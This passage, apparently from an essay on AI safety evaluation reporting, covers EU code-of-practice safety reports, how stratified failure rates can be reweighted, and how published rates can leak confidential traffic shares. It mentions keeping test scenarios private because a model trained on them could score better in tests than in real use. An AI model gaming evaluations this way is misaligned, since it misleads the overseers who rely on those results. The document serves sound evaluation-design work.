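The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume a developer who adheres to the code complies with the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says developers must submit a safety report before release that documents their risk analysis, the model's behavior and any external evaluations. An appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, reproducibility and external validity, which means that results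 under test conditions carry over to real ones. The filled-in record would be good evidence of external validity.

None of these AI documents appears to call for selection probabilities, natural frequencies or the share of traffic that a test leaves out. A developer could give a confidence interval and describe the test carefully without publishing what an outsider needs to convert 10.3% into 49 per 100,000.

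### When traffic shares are confidential

Developers may not want competitors to know what their customers do, but they can still publish the test results for each stratum, with the definitions and the sampling design, because none of this depends on traffic. The hosting company in the example needed only those results and its own frequencies.

Publishing the reweighted rate as well reveals a little about the traffic. For the coding agent, an outsider who knows the failure rate in each stratum and the total can write

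$$0.01\,W_B + 0.2\,W_C = 0.00049,$$

where $W_B$ and $W_C$ are the confidential shares. Stratum C can therefore be at most 0.245% of covered traffic. If the developer also publishes a reweighted rate for a second kind of failure, the outsider will usually have two equations for two unknowns and can solve for both shares. More generally, with $K$ strata, $K-1$ such rates are normally enough, apart from rounding. Publishing the weights gives the shares away at once, since $4.85 \times 0.20$ is 97%.

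Publishing ranges is a reasonable compromise. If the developer states that B makes up between 1% and 5% of covered traffic and C between 0.05% and 0.2%, a reader can work out that the estimate lies between 20 and 90 per 100,000. That range shows the order of magnitude and would expose a large arithmetic mistake. An outside auditor can confirm the exact figure by examining the labelled sample under a confidentiality agreement. The developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the frequency table before the test. The hash doesn't reveal the shares, but it lets the auditor verify later that nobody has changed them.

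Developers can also report a second rate for public traffic, as Williams and colleagues did with WildChat. A developer of coding agents, for example, could label the public SWE-chat sessions and reweight the stress-test results to match them. Outsiders could then check every step of the calculation, although the rate would describe the public sessions and not the developer's own product.

The scenarios may need protection too, because a model trained on them could do better in the test than in real use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping test questions or answers private for this reason. Liu and colleagues faced a related problem and replaced the addresses of confirmed malicious skills with anonymous identifiers. A stress tester can likewise withhold the scenarios and publish one row per episode, with a scenario identifier, the scenario's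 features and selection probability, and the outcome. Others can then reweight the results by any listed feature, though they would still need the transcripts to sort episodes by an unlisted one.
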